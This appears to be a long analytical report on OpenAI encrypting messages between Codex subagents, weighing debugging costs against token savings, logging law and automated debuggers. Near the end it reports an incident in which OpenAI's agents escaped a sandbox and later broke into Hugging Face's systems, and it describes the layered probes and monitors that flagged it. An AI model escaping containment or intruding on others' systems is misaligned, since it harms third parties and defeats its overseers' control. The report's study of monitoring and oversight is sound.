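OpenAI also offers multi-agent systems through its API to companies that build their own products. On 22 November 2026, more than five months after Remizov's report, OpenAI's guide to the service still described an agent message as one that "carries an encrypted message from one agent to another". No later reversal is publicly known.

By then the service supported all the GPT-5.6 models and several newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The guide contains no exception for GPT-5.6 Luna, which had been a readable alternative for Codex users. The service is still in beta, and OpenAI warns that the format of its records may change.

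The API hides somewhat more than Codex did in July, as the table shows.

| Text | Codex with Sol or Terra, July | Multi-agent API, November |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for subagents | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Subagents' messages to the lead agent | Readable | Encrypted |
| Subagents' own output | Readable | Readable |
| Calls to the developer's tools | Readable | Readable |
| Subagents' names | Readable | Readable |

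The second and third rows conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI tells each subagent that its final response goes straight back to the agent that started it, and the guide's sample programs print subagents' output as it arrives. So a developer can probably read a subagent's findings as output, even though the message that delivers them is encrypted. Any other messages a subagent sends while working would stay hidden, as would summaries of the models' reasoning, which the API doesn't support when several agents are running.

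In the chip-shortage run, the developer would lose the two task descriptions and probably keep the findings. The names that the lead agent chooses for its subagents might help. If it called them "causes_2021" and "supply_2026", the developer could tell that it had divided the question properly, but not if it called them "research_a" and "research_b".

The record also shows, in a setting called fork_turns, how much of the lead agent's conversation each subagent received. If a subagent received all of it, it had the user's question, so a vague task description would do less damage. The developer could then suspect the description less, even without having read it.

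A developer could ask the lead agent to choose descriptive names, or ask each subagent to begin its output by restating its task. Neither is as good as the original text, because a name is too short to include much detail and a subagent that misread its task would restate it incorrectly.

In its newer Agents API, OpenAI supplies the tools for starting and messaging subagents, so developers don't have to define them. This saves work, but a team that doesn't build the channel between its agents has less control over what the channel records.

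### OpenAI's own use of logs

Four weeks before it merged the encryption, OpenAI (2026) published *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, which describes how the company controls and monitors the coding agents its staff use. It says that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as which program started or which file changed, so defenders have to work out why Codex acted. Codex's logs help explain this. When a security tool reports something odd, an AI agent at OpenAI reads the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the decisions to approve or refuse an action, and any relevant network decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team.

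None of those records became unreadable in June. The account's list of events that Codex can export through OpenTelemetry doesn't include messages between agents, so OpenAI didn't withdraw something it had promised in May.

The change undercuts the reason OpenAI gave for keeping such logs. When one agent does all the work, the user's request explains much of what it does. A subagent acts on a task that the lead agent wrote, so that task partly explains why the subagent ran a command. An investigator would have the user's request and the command, but not the task that connects them.

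OpenAI's investigators may not have this problem, because the company holds the key. OpenAI offers Codex activity logs to business and education customers through its Compliance Platform, but Vaughan reports that it hasn't disclosed whether those logs keep readable copies of the tasks. If they do, the largest customers could still use them for debugging, and the loss would mainly affect individual developers and small companies. OpenAI still lists observability among the safeguards for its own long-running agents.

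### Why might OpenAI encrypt the tasks?

OpenAI has confirmed the change but not the reason for it. Developers and journalists have mainly suggested two motives, preventing distillation and protecting privacy.

Distillation means training one model on another model's output. A rival could collect many Codex runs, pair each user's request with the tasks the lead agent wrote, and train its own model to divide work the same way. The concern is realistic. The Decoder notes that people suspected that Zhipu AI's open model GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. If OpenAI spent heavily on teaching its models to delegate, it has an ordinary commercial reason to keep the results from competitors.

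Encryption protects only part of that investment, though. A rival can still collect the subagents' commands, code and results, and can often guess the task from them. OpenAI also publishes the standing instructions that its API gives to lead agents and subagents. Only the wording that a lead agent chooses for each task remains secret, and that may well be the most useful part for training.

The privacy explanation starts with some business customers who don't want their code kept on OpenAI's servers. PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI* reports that OpenAI chose not to store past sessions for this reason, although storing them would have been technically simpler. The client instead keeps the conversation and sends it with each request. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that vendors using this arrangement encrypt hidden reasoning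 so that the client can return it without reading or changing it.

This explains why a task passes through the developer's machine, but not why the developer can't read it there. The old protocol also sent tasks through the client, in plaintext, and the machine already held the code that the tasks were about. Encryption may protect a customer whose logs leak, but the customer could also get that protection by encrypting its own logs and keeping the key.

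*Codex Is Still Open Source* also mentions two possible technical reasons for the encryption. OpenAI may want to ensure that nothing, such as malicious software on the developer's machine, alters a task on its way to the subagent. A digital seal would prevent this and leave the text readable. Or OpenAI may have wanted one system for all its hosted agents, and found it easiest to handle tasks like the reasoning and compacted history it was already encrypting. In that case, developers could have lost access to the text without anyone deciding to stop them from debugging.

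Of these motives, only preventing distillation requires OpenAI to hide the tasks from its own customers. OpenAI could satisfy the others and still provide the readable copy. It had not done so by November, which is mild evidence that it wants to prevent distillation, but an unfinished protocol and a long list of other work would cause the same delay.

Most developers arguably lose little when the text is hidden. Many Codex users judge the finished code by running it, and if it fails, they ask Codex to fix it without reading any tasks. The developers who complained are probably those who use subagents most heavily or have to answer for the results. OpenAI could reasonably weigh their loss against the risk of helping a competitor. A setting for customers who need the text would reduce that loss, but it would expose the text to competitors again unless OpenAI limited who could use it.

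### Do logging laws require readable messages?

Some critics argued that European law would soon force vendors to act. On 24 July 2026, Vaughan wrote that enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would begin on 2 August. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* opens with the same date and calls the encryption a structural compliance gap, but says further down that the EU had postponed the rules.

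EU negotiators did agree in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, and the amendment came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The August date was therefore still in the law when Vaughan wrote the first article, but it never took effect. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. OpenAI didn't breach these duties by encrypting messages in 2026, because the duties didn't yet apply.

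It is also doubtful that they will require readable messages between agents. Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Vaughan takes this to mean full traceability, with every input and decision recorded, but the Act requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and records of events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It doesn't mention messages between agents. A company might comply by keeping the user's request, the tool records and the final result, though a regulator might decide that those leave too much unexplained.

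The Act classifies an AI system mainly by its intended use, so using Codex to write firmware for a medical device doesn't make Codex part of the device. This weakens Vaughan's other claim, that it is easy to argue a coding tool is high-risk when a team uses it to write medical or financial software.

The duties are more likely to matter to a company that builds, say, a hiring product on OpenAI's multi-agent API, because the encrypted messages would then pass between agents inside a high-risk system. The company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so its lawyers might insist on readable records or another supplier. That could give OpenAI a reason to provide readable records from late 2027, but the law put little direct pressure on OpenAI in 2026.

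### What developers did, and what it achieved

The public protest against the Codex change was modest. Remizov's report had more than 20 approving reactions by 17 July, and technology sites in several languages covered it. One developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic, according to the French report. Other developers stopped using subagents or moved to third-party open-source tools, but nobody has published how many did either.

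Most of the practical advice was about working around the encryption. The table lists the main suggestions from Vaughan's articles and one from a user on OpenAI's forum.

| Workaround | Would it restore the text? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | Yes | It is the smallest GPT-5.6 model |
| Run separate Codex sessions and pass text between them | Yes | The developer has to write the coordination |
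| Force Sol and Terra onto the old protocol | Probably | The settings need regular updating and may break other features |
| Use Remizov's fork | It adds a second version | It is unofficial and may miss security fixes |
| Record each task just before the client starts a subagent | Probably not | The client has only the ciphertext |
| Read the task when Codex asks for approval | Probably not | The same |

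Vaughan warns that recording each task might capture only ciphertext. If OpenAI's servers encrypt the task before the client receives it, as *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes, the recording can't capture anything else. Approval requests would then also show only ciphertext, although Vaughan says they contain the text before encryption.

Running separate sessions is the most dependable choice. One session writes its recommendation to a file, and the developer's own program gives that text to the next session as an ordinary prompt. The developer can read, store or edit the text on the way. But the program has to decide when to start a session and what to pass on, which is much of the work that subagents were supposed to remove.

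The forum user found the third workaround while trying to solve another problem. In the first post of the thread, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a developer complained that subagents now used the same model as the lead agent. The developer could no longer plan with a strong model and hand the work to a cheaper one, and had gone back to copying text between sessions. So the new protocol had made some developers' systems more expensive as well as harder to debug.

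Another user in *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning* had switched the new protocol off, and Codex showed it as off, but Sol and Terra kept using it because a catalogue of models overrode the setting. The user saved a copy of the catalogue, changed the protocol version for those two models, and set Codex to read the copy. All three GPT-5.6 models then used the old protocol. OpenAI hadn't encrypted that protocol, so the change should also make the tasks readable, though the user was testing the choice of model rather than readability.

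The fix is fragile. The user has to replace the saved catalogue by hand whenever OpenAI changes a model's details. The fix may also interfere with Ultra, a setting in which Sol and Terra start subagents without being told to. It works only as long as OpenAI's servers accept the old protocol from those models.

Vendors changed little in response to developers' complaints. Google replied sympathetically to its critics but kept the summaries. OpenAI apparently restored readable tasks for one older model, but it did not provide the plaintext copy developers had requested, and five months later it described encrypted messages as the normal format for its newest models. Developers had more success with workarounds, since those willing to do extra work could still get readable tasks from Luna or from separate sessions.

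This doesn't show that developers would lose a more serious dispute. Both vendors left them a good deal of evidence, and Google also gave them summaries. If OpenAI had also hidden the subagents' commands and code changes, many more of its customers would have been unable to work, and the protest would probably have been much larger.

The cases also don't show what happens when customers leave in large numbers. A customer who switched to another vendor's coding agent would give up Sol and Terra, and a developer who chose those models for their ability may not think readable tasks are worth the loss. Most of the workarounds make the encryption easier to tolerate while keeping developers on OpenAI's models, so the company continues to collect the same fees.

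## Do the debugging costs outweigh the savings?

Encryption made Codex harder to debug without saving its users any computation. A team that switches its own agents to latent messages does save computation, and can weigh the savings against the cost of slower debugging and more failures. If a product has few runs, slower debugging alone probably costs more than the switch saves. With millions of runs, whether the switch saves money depends mainly on how many more failures it causes, which nobody has measured.

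### A break-even calculation

Over a month, unreadable messages save

S = N × c × m × f

and cost

D = I × h × w + N × p × L

The table defines the terms. The values are illustrative.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Runs per month | To be found |
| c | Computing cost of one run with text messages | $0.50 |
| m | Share of that cost spent on messages | 20% |
| f | Fraction of the message cost saved | 70% |
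| I | Failures that engineers investigate per month | 40 |
| h | Extra hours per investigation | 5 |
| w | Cost of an engineer's hour | $100 |
| p | Added failure rate | 0, then 0.1 percentage points |
| L | Loss per failure | $100 |

The saving is $0.07 a run, and the extra investigation time costs $20,000 a month. The two sides are equal when

N = I × h × w / (c × m × f − p × L)

With no added failures, this gives about 286,000 runs a month. If one more run in every 1,000 fails, the added failures cost $0.10 a run. That is more than the saving, so every run adds to the loss and the switch never pays for itself.

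Slower repairs could easily cause an increase that small. If a fault breaks 1% of runs and engineers take three days longer to fix it, that month's failure rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. The team might not notice the rise, because if 5% of runs normally fail, it would need about 750,000 runs with each kind of message for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 5.1%.

The example also assumes that the number of investigations doesn't rise as the product grows. If investigations grow in proportion to runs, the switch saves money only if engineers investigate fewer than about one run in 7,100, however many runs there are. Microsoft's Azure team could review about one in 200 of its agent's runs. If each review took five hours longer, the extra time would cost $2.50 per run, averaged over all runs.

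### What messages cost at current prices

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the same input and output prices for Claude Fable 5.2. At these prices, the chip-shortage trace, with 26,118 input tokens and 3,020 output tokens, would cost 33 cents without caching. About 10 cents of this would go to writing and reading the messages. They make up 30% of the cost but only 14% of the tokens, because about half of the message tokens are output, which costs five times as much as input.

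The next table applies the same calculation to cheaper models. Sol's prices come from a Japanese news report, マイナビニュース's *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), and Luna's come from The Indian Express's *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the run | Saved if messages cost 70% less | Runs a month to recover $20,000 |
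|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 33¢ | 6.9¢ | 290,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 8.2¢ | 1.7¢ | 1.2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.4¢ | 0.09¢ | 23 million |

The share spent on messages is high here because each subagent searches only once. If each made ten searches that returned 8,000 tokens apiece, the run would cost about $1.80 with Astra, even with caching. Messages would account for 5% to 6% of that, and the saving per run would stay at about 7 cents.

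Some tasks cost more than this. マイナビニュース reports that tasks in a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis cost an average of $4.00 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 with Sol, both at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, averaged $6.24. Engineers' wages don't fall with token prices, so if the other terms stay the same, a product needs 56% more runs to break even at $4.00 per task than at $6.24.

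Caching also reduces the saving, particularly in systems where agents keep rereading a shared history. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a 1,000-token message costs 4 cents to write, 0.8 cents to read for the first time and 0.04 cents for each cached rereading, so 100 cached rereadings cost as much as writing it. With Fable 5.2, each cached rereading costs 0.02 cents, although Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price to cache text for five minutes.

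A method can therefore cut message tokens a lot and the bill very little. It can even raise the bill, as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Studies that remove links between agents often count each agent's output once for every agent that receives it. If four agents each send 1,000 tokens to the other three, the count is 12,000. Removing half the links cuts it to 6,000. But if the method also adds 2,000 tokens of instructions to each agent's prompt, the agents read 2,000 more tokens in total than before. The paper favors counting all the tokens in the prompts, which is closer to the bill but still treats cached and uncached tokens alike and leaves out the cost of the tokens the agents write.

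### Cheaper ways to save that keep the text

Savings from unreadable messages should be measured against the best readable alternative, not the long messages agents write by default. The PACT protocol from Huang and colleagues used 38.7% fewer tokens while keeping messages readable. If short text saves that share of the message cost and vectors save 70%, making the messages unreadable saves only another 31% of the original cost. This raises break-even in the illustrative example from 286,000 to about 640,000 runs a month. The comparison is rough because PACT's figure covers all tokens, not just messages.

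Using a cheaper model for the subagents may save more than either. If the lead agent in the chip-shortage run stays on GPT-6.2 Astra and both subagents use Sol, the run costs 14 cents instead of 33, saving nearly three times as much as latent messages would. Every message also stays readable. The reports might get worse, but OpenAI says Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost.

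After that change, latent messages would save less than 3 cents a run, because Sol writes the findings more cheaply. They would also need a translator between the two models' internal numbers. A team may therefore have to choose between a latent channel and cheap subagents.

### What an hour of debugging costs

The illustrative $100 an hour is close to what a developer's time costs employers. Developers' median pay was $135,980 a year in May 2025, or about $65 an hour over 2,080 hours, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Wages made up 70% of private employers' labour costs in June 2026, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). If that share holds for developers, an hour costs about $93, or about $113 at software publishers, where median pay is $164,550.

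The five extra hours are much harder to support. No published study has measured debugging time with readable and opaque messages side by side. The available figures are for people looking for faults in readable traces:

| Study | Runs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | Magentic-One, 33 steps on average | 31 minutes per expert |
| In and colleagues | Generated systems, 8 steps on average | 14 minutes per expert |
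| *TRAIL* (2025) | General questions | 30 minutes, or about 110 with checking |
| *TRAIL* | Programming tasks | 40 minutes, or about 120 with checking |

The checking in *TRAIL* was four further rounds of review, which a team repairing its own product would probably skip. Half an hour of a developer's time costs about $47, so reading a single trace can cost more than 100 runs at Astra's prices. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares the cost of labelling traces across studies, assumes only $20 an hour. That rate may suit hired annotators, but developers cost more than four times as much.

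These times also leave out the repair. Participants in the study by Sheng and colleagues, for example, didn't have to test a fix. Some of the work may take just as long without readable messages. Zhang and colleagues describe annotators revisiting websites to find out whether a page lacked the information or an agent had missed it, and they would need to do that even if they could read the messages.

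The TraceElephant tests allow a rough guess at the extra time. With agents' inputs removed, the main method found 19% of faulty steps, down from 30%. If a developer had the same odds on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures, the average number of attempts needed would rise from 3.3 to 5.3. At an hour per attempt, each investigation would take two extra hours instead of five extra hours. With developers at $93 an hour, 40 investigations a month would then cost an extra $7,440, and break-even would fall to about 106,000 runs. But the tests used an automated debugger and didn't hide exactly what opaque messages would hide. The calculation also ignores that people learn from failed attempts.

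A direct experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could give developers the same failed runs and tool records, show the agents' messages to only half of the developers, and time how long each one takes to produce a repair that passes its tests.

### Token bills larger than wages

An engineer's time usually costs far more than a single run, but some people now use computation that costs more per day than employing them does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up 62% from September, and that use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day. By comparison, eight hours of the median US developer's time cost about $750.

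If messages between agents made up 20% of the median researcher's use and 70% of that could be saved, the saving would be $336 a day, enough to pay for about three and a half extra hours of debugging at $93 an hour. If messages made up only 5%, the saving would be $84 a day, which wouldn't pay for one hour. OpenAI doesn't publish what share of use goes to messages. Its figures are also at list prices, which presumably exceed what the company pays to run its own models, and its researchers probably earn much more than the median developer.

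### Three kinds of product

The next table compares three invented products. In all of them, messages make up 20% of the computing cost, latent messages save 70% of that, and each investigation takes two extra hours at $93 an hour. A run of the business tool costs $4.00, Astra's average in the Artificial Analysis tests. A run of the consumer product costs 8 cents, roughly the cost of the chip-shortage run with Sol. The vendor runs similar agents on its own models, at an assumed cost of half the list price.

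| | Business tool | Consumer product | Vendor's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 2,000 | 5 million | 200 million |
| Saved on messages | $1,120 | $56,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Investigations per month | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Extra investigation cost | $1,860 | $18,600 | $186,000 |
| Left before added failures | −$740 | $37,400 | $934,000 |
| Added failure rate that removes the gain, at $5 per failure | No gain to remove | 0.15 points | 0.09 points |

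The business tool loses money even if latent messages cause no additional failures. Its owner might save money overall by investigating fewer faults, but customers who pay for a tool, such as one that reviews contracts, are unlikely to accept that. A failure in such a tool could also cost far more than $5.

The consumer product gains because one repair can help millions of users, so the number of investigations grows more slowly than the number of runs. But a company that rents Sol can't build a latent channel itself. It would need OpenAI to offer one and pass on the saving, or it would have to run an open model on its own computers. With a model as cheap as Luna, the saving would be about $2,800 a month, far too little to cover the extra investigations.

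The vendor has the strongest reason to switch because it controls the models and its scale makes the cost of investigations small. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that OpenAI's products have more than a billion weekly users, so 200 million runs a month is only one run for every five users. Yet an increase in failures of less than one run in 1,000 is enough to erase the vendor's gain.

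Vendors can also save money without changing the messages. According to The Tribune, OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20% through software improvements that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped make. Latent messages would save 14% in the vendor example, and only on multi-agent runs. A vendor could do both, but each cut in computing costs reduces how much money the next one saves.

### Do latent messages suit tightly coupled agents?

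Liu recommends latent messages when the agents are tightly coupled, their models are compatible, the user doesn't need to see their exchanges, and speed is essential. Earlier in the same survey, Liu also requires that developers be able to interpret the channel well enough to debug it. The final list of conditions omits this requirement, which makes the recommendation look safer than it is.

Users rarely need to see messages between agents, so that condition excludes very little. Tight coupling is a more useful condition, but it increases both the time a faster channel saves and the difficulty of debugging. In Liu's example, an executor has to wait for a planner's plan, so a faster channel speeds up the whole run. But the executor also acts on the plan immediately, and if it does something wrong, a developer who can't read the plan may not know which agent to repair. Planning mistakes are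 already hard to find, as TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs showed.

Tight coupling does less harm if the executor's work is easy to check. When an executor writes code and runs a good set of tests, the tests can catch a bad plan quickly, even though they won't show what the plan contained.

For speed, Liu gives a separate break-even condition:

time saved > setup time + S/B + alignment time + injection time

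Here S is the size of the message (not the monthly saving above) and B is the speed of the connection. Alignment means translating the message for the receiver's model, and injection means loading it. By this test, sending subagent A's cache would save time between two chips in the same server but not over a 300-megabit Wi-Fi connection, where the transfer takes about as long as writing the findings.

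The formula doesn't put a price on the time, but Anthropic's fast mode gives some idea of what customers will pay. It costs twice the normal price for output up to 2.5 times as fast. For the chip-shortage run, it would add 33 cents, nearly five times the 6.9 cents that latent messages would save on tokens. If customers valued the speed of latent messages at the full 33 cents, that value plus the token savings would recover $20,000 a month with only about 50,000 runs. But customers can use fast mode to get speed and keep the text, so 33 cents is probably near the most that a comparable speed-up is worth.

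For products that need strict auditing, Liu's decision guide recommends combining text with vectors. In the chip-shortage run, keeping the two task descriptions in text and sending only the findings as vectors would lose little of the saving, because the descriptions account for about 3% of the message cost. That share would rise to about a sixth if each description grew to 200 tokens.

### When one party saves and another pays

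The calculation so far adds up everyone's gains and losses. A vendor will compare only its own. If it keeps a share k of the saving and bears debugging and failure costs of Dᵥ, it gains from the switch when

k × S > Dᵥ

even if the total cost D is greater than S.

In the vendor example, the switch stops being worthwhile overall when it adds 0.09 points to the failure rate. If customers bear $4 of the $5 lost in each failure and the vendor keeps the whole saving, the vendor gains until the added failure rate reaches 0.47 points. Between those two rates, the vendor makes money from a change that loses money overall. That range is wider if customers also do some of the extra investigation.

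Who receives the saving depends on how the vendor charges. Customers on a flat subscription pay the same whether agents send text or vectors, so the vendor keeps the saving unless it lowers the price or raises usage limits. Customers who pay by the token might pay less, depending on what the vendor decides to charge for vectors. Competition can force vendors to share savings. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the promotional prices of their predecessors, it said it was passing on the savings from better caching and more efficient computing, according to The Indian Express.

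A discount could compensate customers for harder debugging. The business tool's computing bill is $8,000 a month, and it would take a discount of about 23% to cover the extra investigations. Latent messages save only 14%, so the vendor would lose money on a discount that large. The vendor could afford a sufficient discount for the consumer product, because its extra investigations would cost less than 5% of its computing bill. A vendor might therefore do best to offer both latent and readable messages and let customers choose.

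Encrypting messages, as Codex does, saves no computing, so the vendor has no savings to share with customers. Encryption may protect the vendor from competitors, but it makes debugging harder for customers. That protection doesn't naturally lead to a discount on tokens, so customers would have to bargain for one.

Splitting the costs between two parties can also favour readable messages. If a consultancy builds and maintains a multi-agent product for a fixed fee while its client pays for the tokens, the client gets the savings from latent messages and the consultancy does the extra debugging. The consultancy then has a reason to keep the messages in text even when latent messages would save more than they cost overall.

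## Will messages need to be readable when AI does the debugging?

Readable messages are valuable partly because they save engineers' time, which is expensive, but models are taking over some of the engineers' work. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took an average of 22 minutes to find the decisive failure in a run, which costs about $34 at $93 an hour. The paper's software analyses a run for about 18 cents. If models can also repair the failures they find, developers may rarely need to read what their agents wrote to each other.

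### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Many automated debuggers read a log and name a suspect. *DoVer* presents a tool that also tests whether the suspicion is right.

1. A model divides the log into trials. Each trial starts when the lead agent makes or revises its plan.
2. For each trial, the model names the agent and step it suspects and gives a reason.
3. The model turns the reason into an edit. It can rewrite an instruction to a subagent or change the lead agent's plan.
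4. The software restores the run to the suspect step, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times, because results vary.

In the chip-shortage run, DoVer might replace "Research the semiconductor shortage" with an instruction to look for the causes of the 2021 shortage. If at least two of the three new reports are correct, DoVer counts the diagnosis as validated. When an edit doesn't repair the run, a model checks whether the agents followed the edit and how much closer they came to the answer. It measures progress as

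(milestones reached after the edit − milestones reached before) / total milestones

with up to five milestones per task. If the agents follow the edit in at least two runs and make little progress, the diagnosis is refuted. If they don't follow it, the test is usually inconclusive.

The researchers judged DoVer by its repairs because they didn't trust the Who&When benchmark's labels for which step was at fault. They reviewed 29 cases and found 14 of the labels doubtful, often because a run contained several trials with separate mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the doubtful ones.

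The table gives DoVer's results. The first three rows are from Magentic-One runs, and the last is from a team of maths agents built with AG2. Both the agents and the debugger used GPT-4o.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Trials edited | Reruns that succeeded | Diagnoses validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
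| GAIA, mixed difficulty (general questions) | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school maths) | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses were partially validated, meaning the edit brought the agents closer to the answer but did not repair the run. The maths result looks better than it is because DoVer produced an edit for only 141 of the 214 failed runs. The model sometimes wrongly concluded that no agent had made a mistake.

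Testing exposed wrong diagnoses. In one run, the model blamed the web agent for not finding a data file, so DoVer told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened that file. It followed the instruction and failed again, which refuted the diagnosis.

Many of the inconclusive tests involved problems that no message could fix. The web agent couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files properly. After the researchers repaired those tools, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

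### How many repairs are luck?

DoVer's main results don't include reruns without an edit, so they can't show how many of its repairs were due to luck. *Repair or Resample?*, published in August 2026, compares reruns with and without an edit for a similar method, using 536 failed runs of web tasks by three multi-agent systems.

In this method, rules and a model check each step for symptoms such as repeated work or an action that doesn't match the agent's plan. When a step looks suspicious, the software restores the run to that point, adds an instruction to address the symptom, and continues.

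| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the whole task | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Have a critic review the answer, then restart | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with a repair instruction | 1 | 20.2% |

The targeted method repaired about 108 failures, while restarting repaired 37. This is stronger evidence than DoVer's that diagnosis helps. However, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of giving a better instruction.

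It also suggests that luck explains only part of DoVer's success. Three restarts repaired 8.8% of the Magentic-One failures, or about 3% per attempt if the attempts were independent. DoVer's reruns on the same system succeeded at least 17.6% of the time. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough.

The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. An automated debugger therefore can't reliably conclude from one success after an edit that the edit worked.

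Agents can give a correct answer even when the fault hasn't been repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents failed because the pages they extracted didn't contain the data. When restarted, they gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they were relying on general historical patterns. Automatic scoring counted this as a repair, and only someone who read the text would have known that the agents still hadn't found the data.

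### AgentRx checks each step against rules

AgentRx, Microsoft's diagnostic tool, looks for the first failure that a run never recovers from. It starts by writing rules that the run should satisfy, some based on the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others on the task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that a step must pass. For example, when a shop's agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, the test is to count the options in the shop's data and see whether the number matches.

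AgentRx records every broken rule with the evidence for it. A model then reads this record and the run, and identifies the step where the failure occurred and the type of failure. Barke and colleagues tested the tool with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that people had labelled.

| Runs | Number | Correct step, model alone | Correct step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
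| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on earlier work by an average of 75%, but the earlier work here is an adapted Who&When method. Compared with the same model working alone, the gain averages about 7 percentage points. Even that overstates the gain, because the last column uses the best of several versions of AgentRx for each set of runs. On the cloud incidents, the best version didn't use the record of broken rules. Those incidents also had a median of three steps, which makes the right step easier to find.

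The evidence can mislead the model doing the debugging. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent planned as though it had downloaded a PDF when it hadn't. AgentRx instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked a much later step. Barke and colleagues warn that people may trust such explanations too much.

### The argument that models won't need readable text

A model might be able to follow messages that people can't. If agents developed a dense shorthand, a developer could give the log to another model and ask what went wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats what a human can follow as a lower bound on what any monitor can follow. That assumption is reasonable, but DoVer and AgentRx haven't been tested on messages in a private shorthand, so it is still a conjecture that they would work as well on such messages.

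The idea that debuggers will read latent messages directly is more speculative. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that a separate AI system might recover readable reasoning from a model that encodes its reasoning or writes none. So far, decoders have done best with text the sender had read, rather than with instructions composed in vectors.

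OpenAI already monitors its models with probes that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can review the whole transcript before people receive an alert.

OpenAI tested this system on records of an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The test covered all the layers together, so it doesn't show what the probes could do alone. Although OpenAI has full access to its models' internals, it still uses text to work out what happened.

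Automated debugging could weaken the pressure on vendors to let customers read agents' messages, even without progress in reading vectors. OpenAI could run a debugger on Codex's decrypted tasks and tell a customer, "The lead agent didn't ask for the causes of the 2021 shortage." The customer would get a useful diagnosis without seeing the task. Many customers might accept this, particularly if the suggested fixes usually worked.

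### Why automated debuggers still depend on text

DoVer couldn't rewrite the lead agent's messages if they were opaque. It also needs detailed logs and a way to restore the agents to an earlier state, and its developers say systems that hide their workings would need extra instrumentation.

AgentRx depends less on messages. If messages were opaque, it could still compare tool calls with the tools' specifications, and the T-shirt rule would still work because the customer sees the agent's claim. But between 18% and 33% of the decisive failures in its four sets of runs came from agents not following instructions or a plan. If those instructions were in an opaque message, AgentRx couldn't check whether the agent had followed them.

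This dependence on text is weak evidence that future tools will need it, because researchers built the current ones for agents that already write to each other in text. If many products used latent messages, researchers would have a reason to build different tools.

The need for compatibility may keep messages in text for longer. A company may use agents from several vendors and want one debugger for all of them. Any language model can read a text log, but a tool that reads vectors needs access to each model's internals and probably has to be trained again for each one.

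Vendors restrict access even to the text of their models' reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries, while Anthropic left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. Google displayed its models' thinking in a web console. An outside debugger has to work with what each vendor provides, and vendors reluctant to share written reasoning seem unlikely to share their models' internal vectors.

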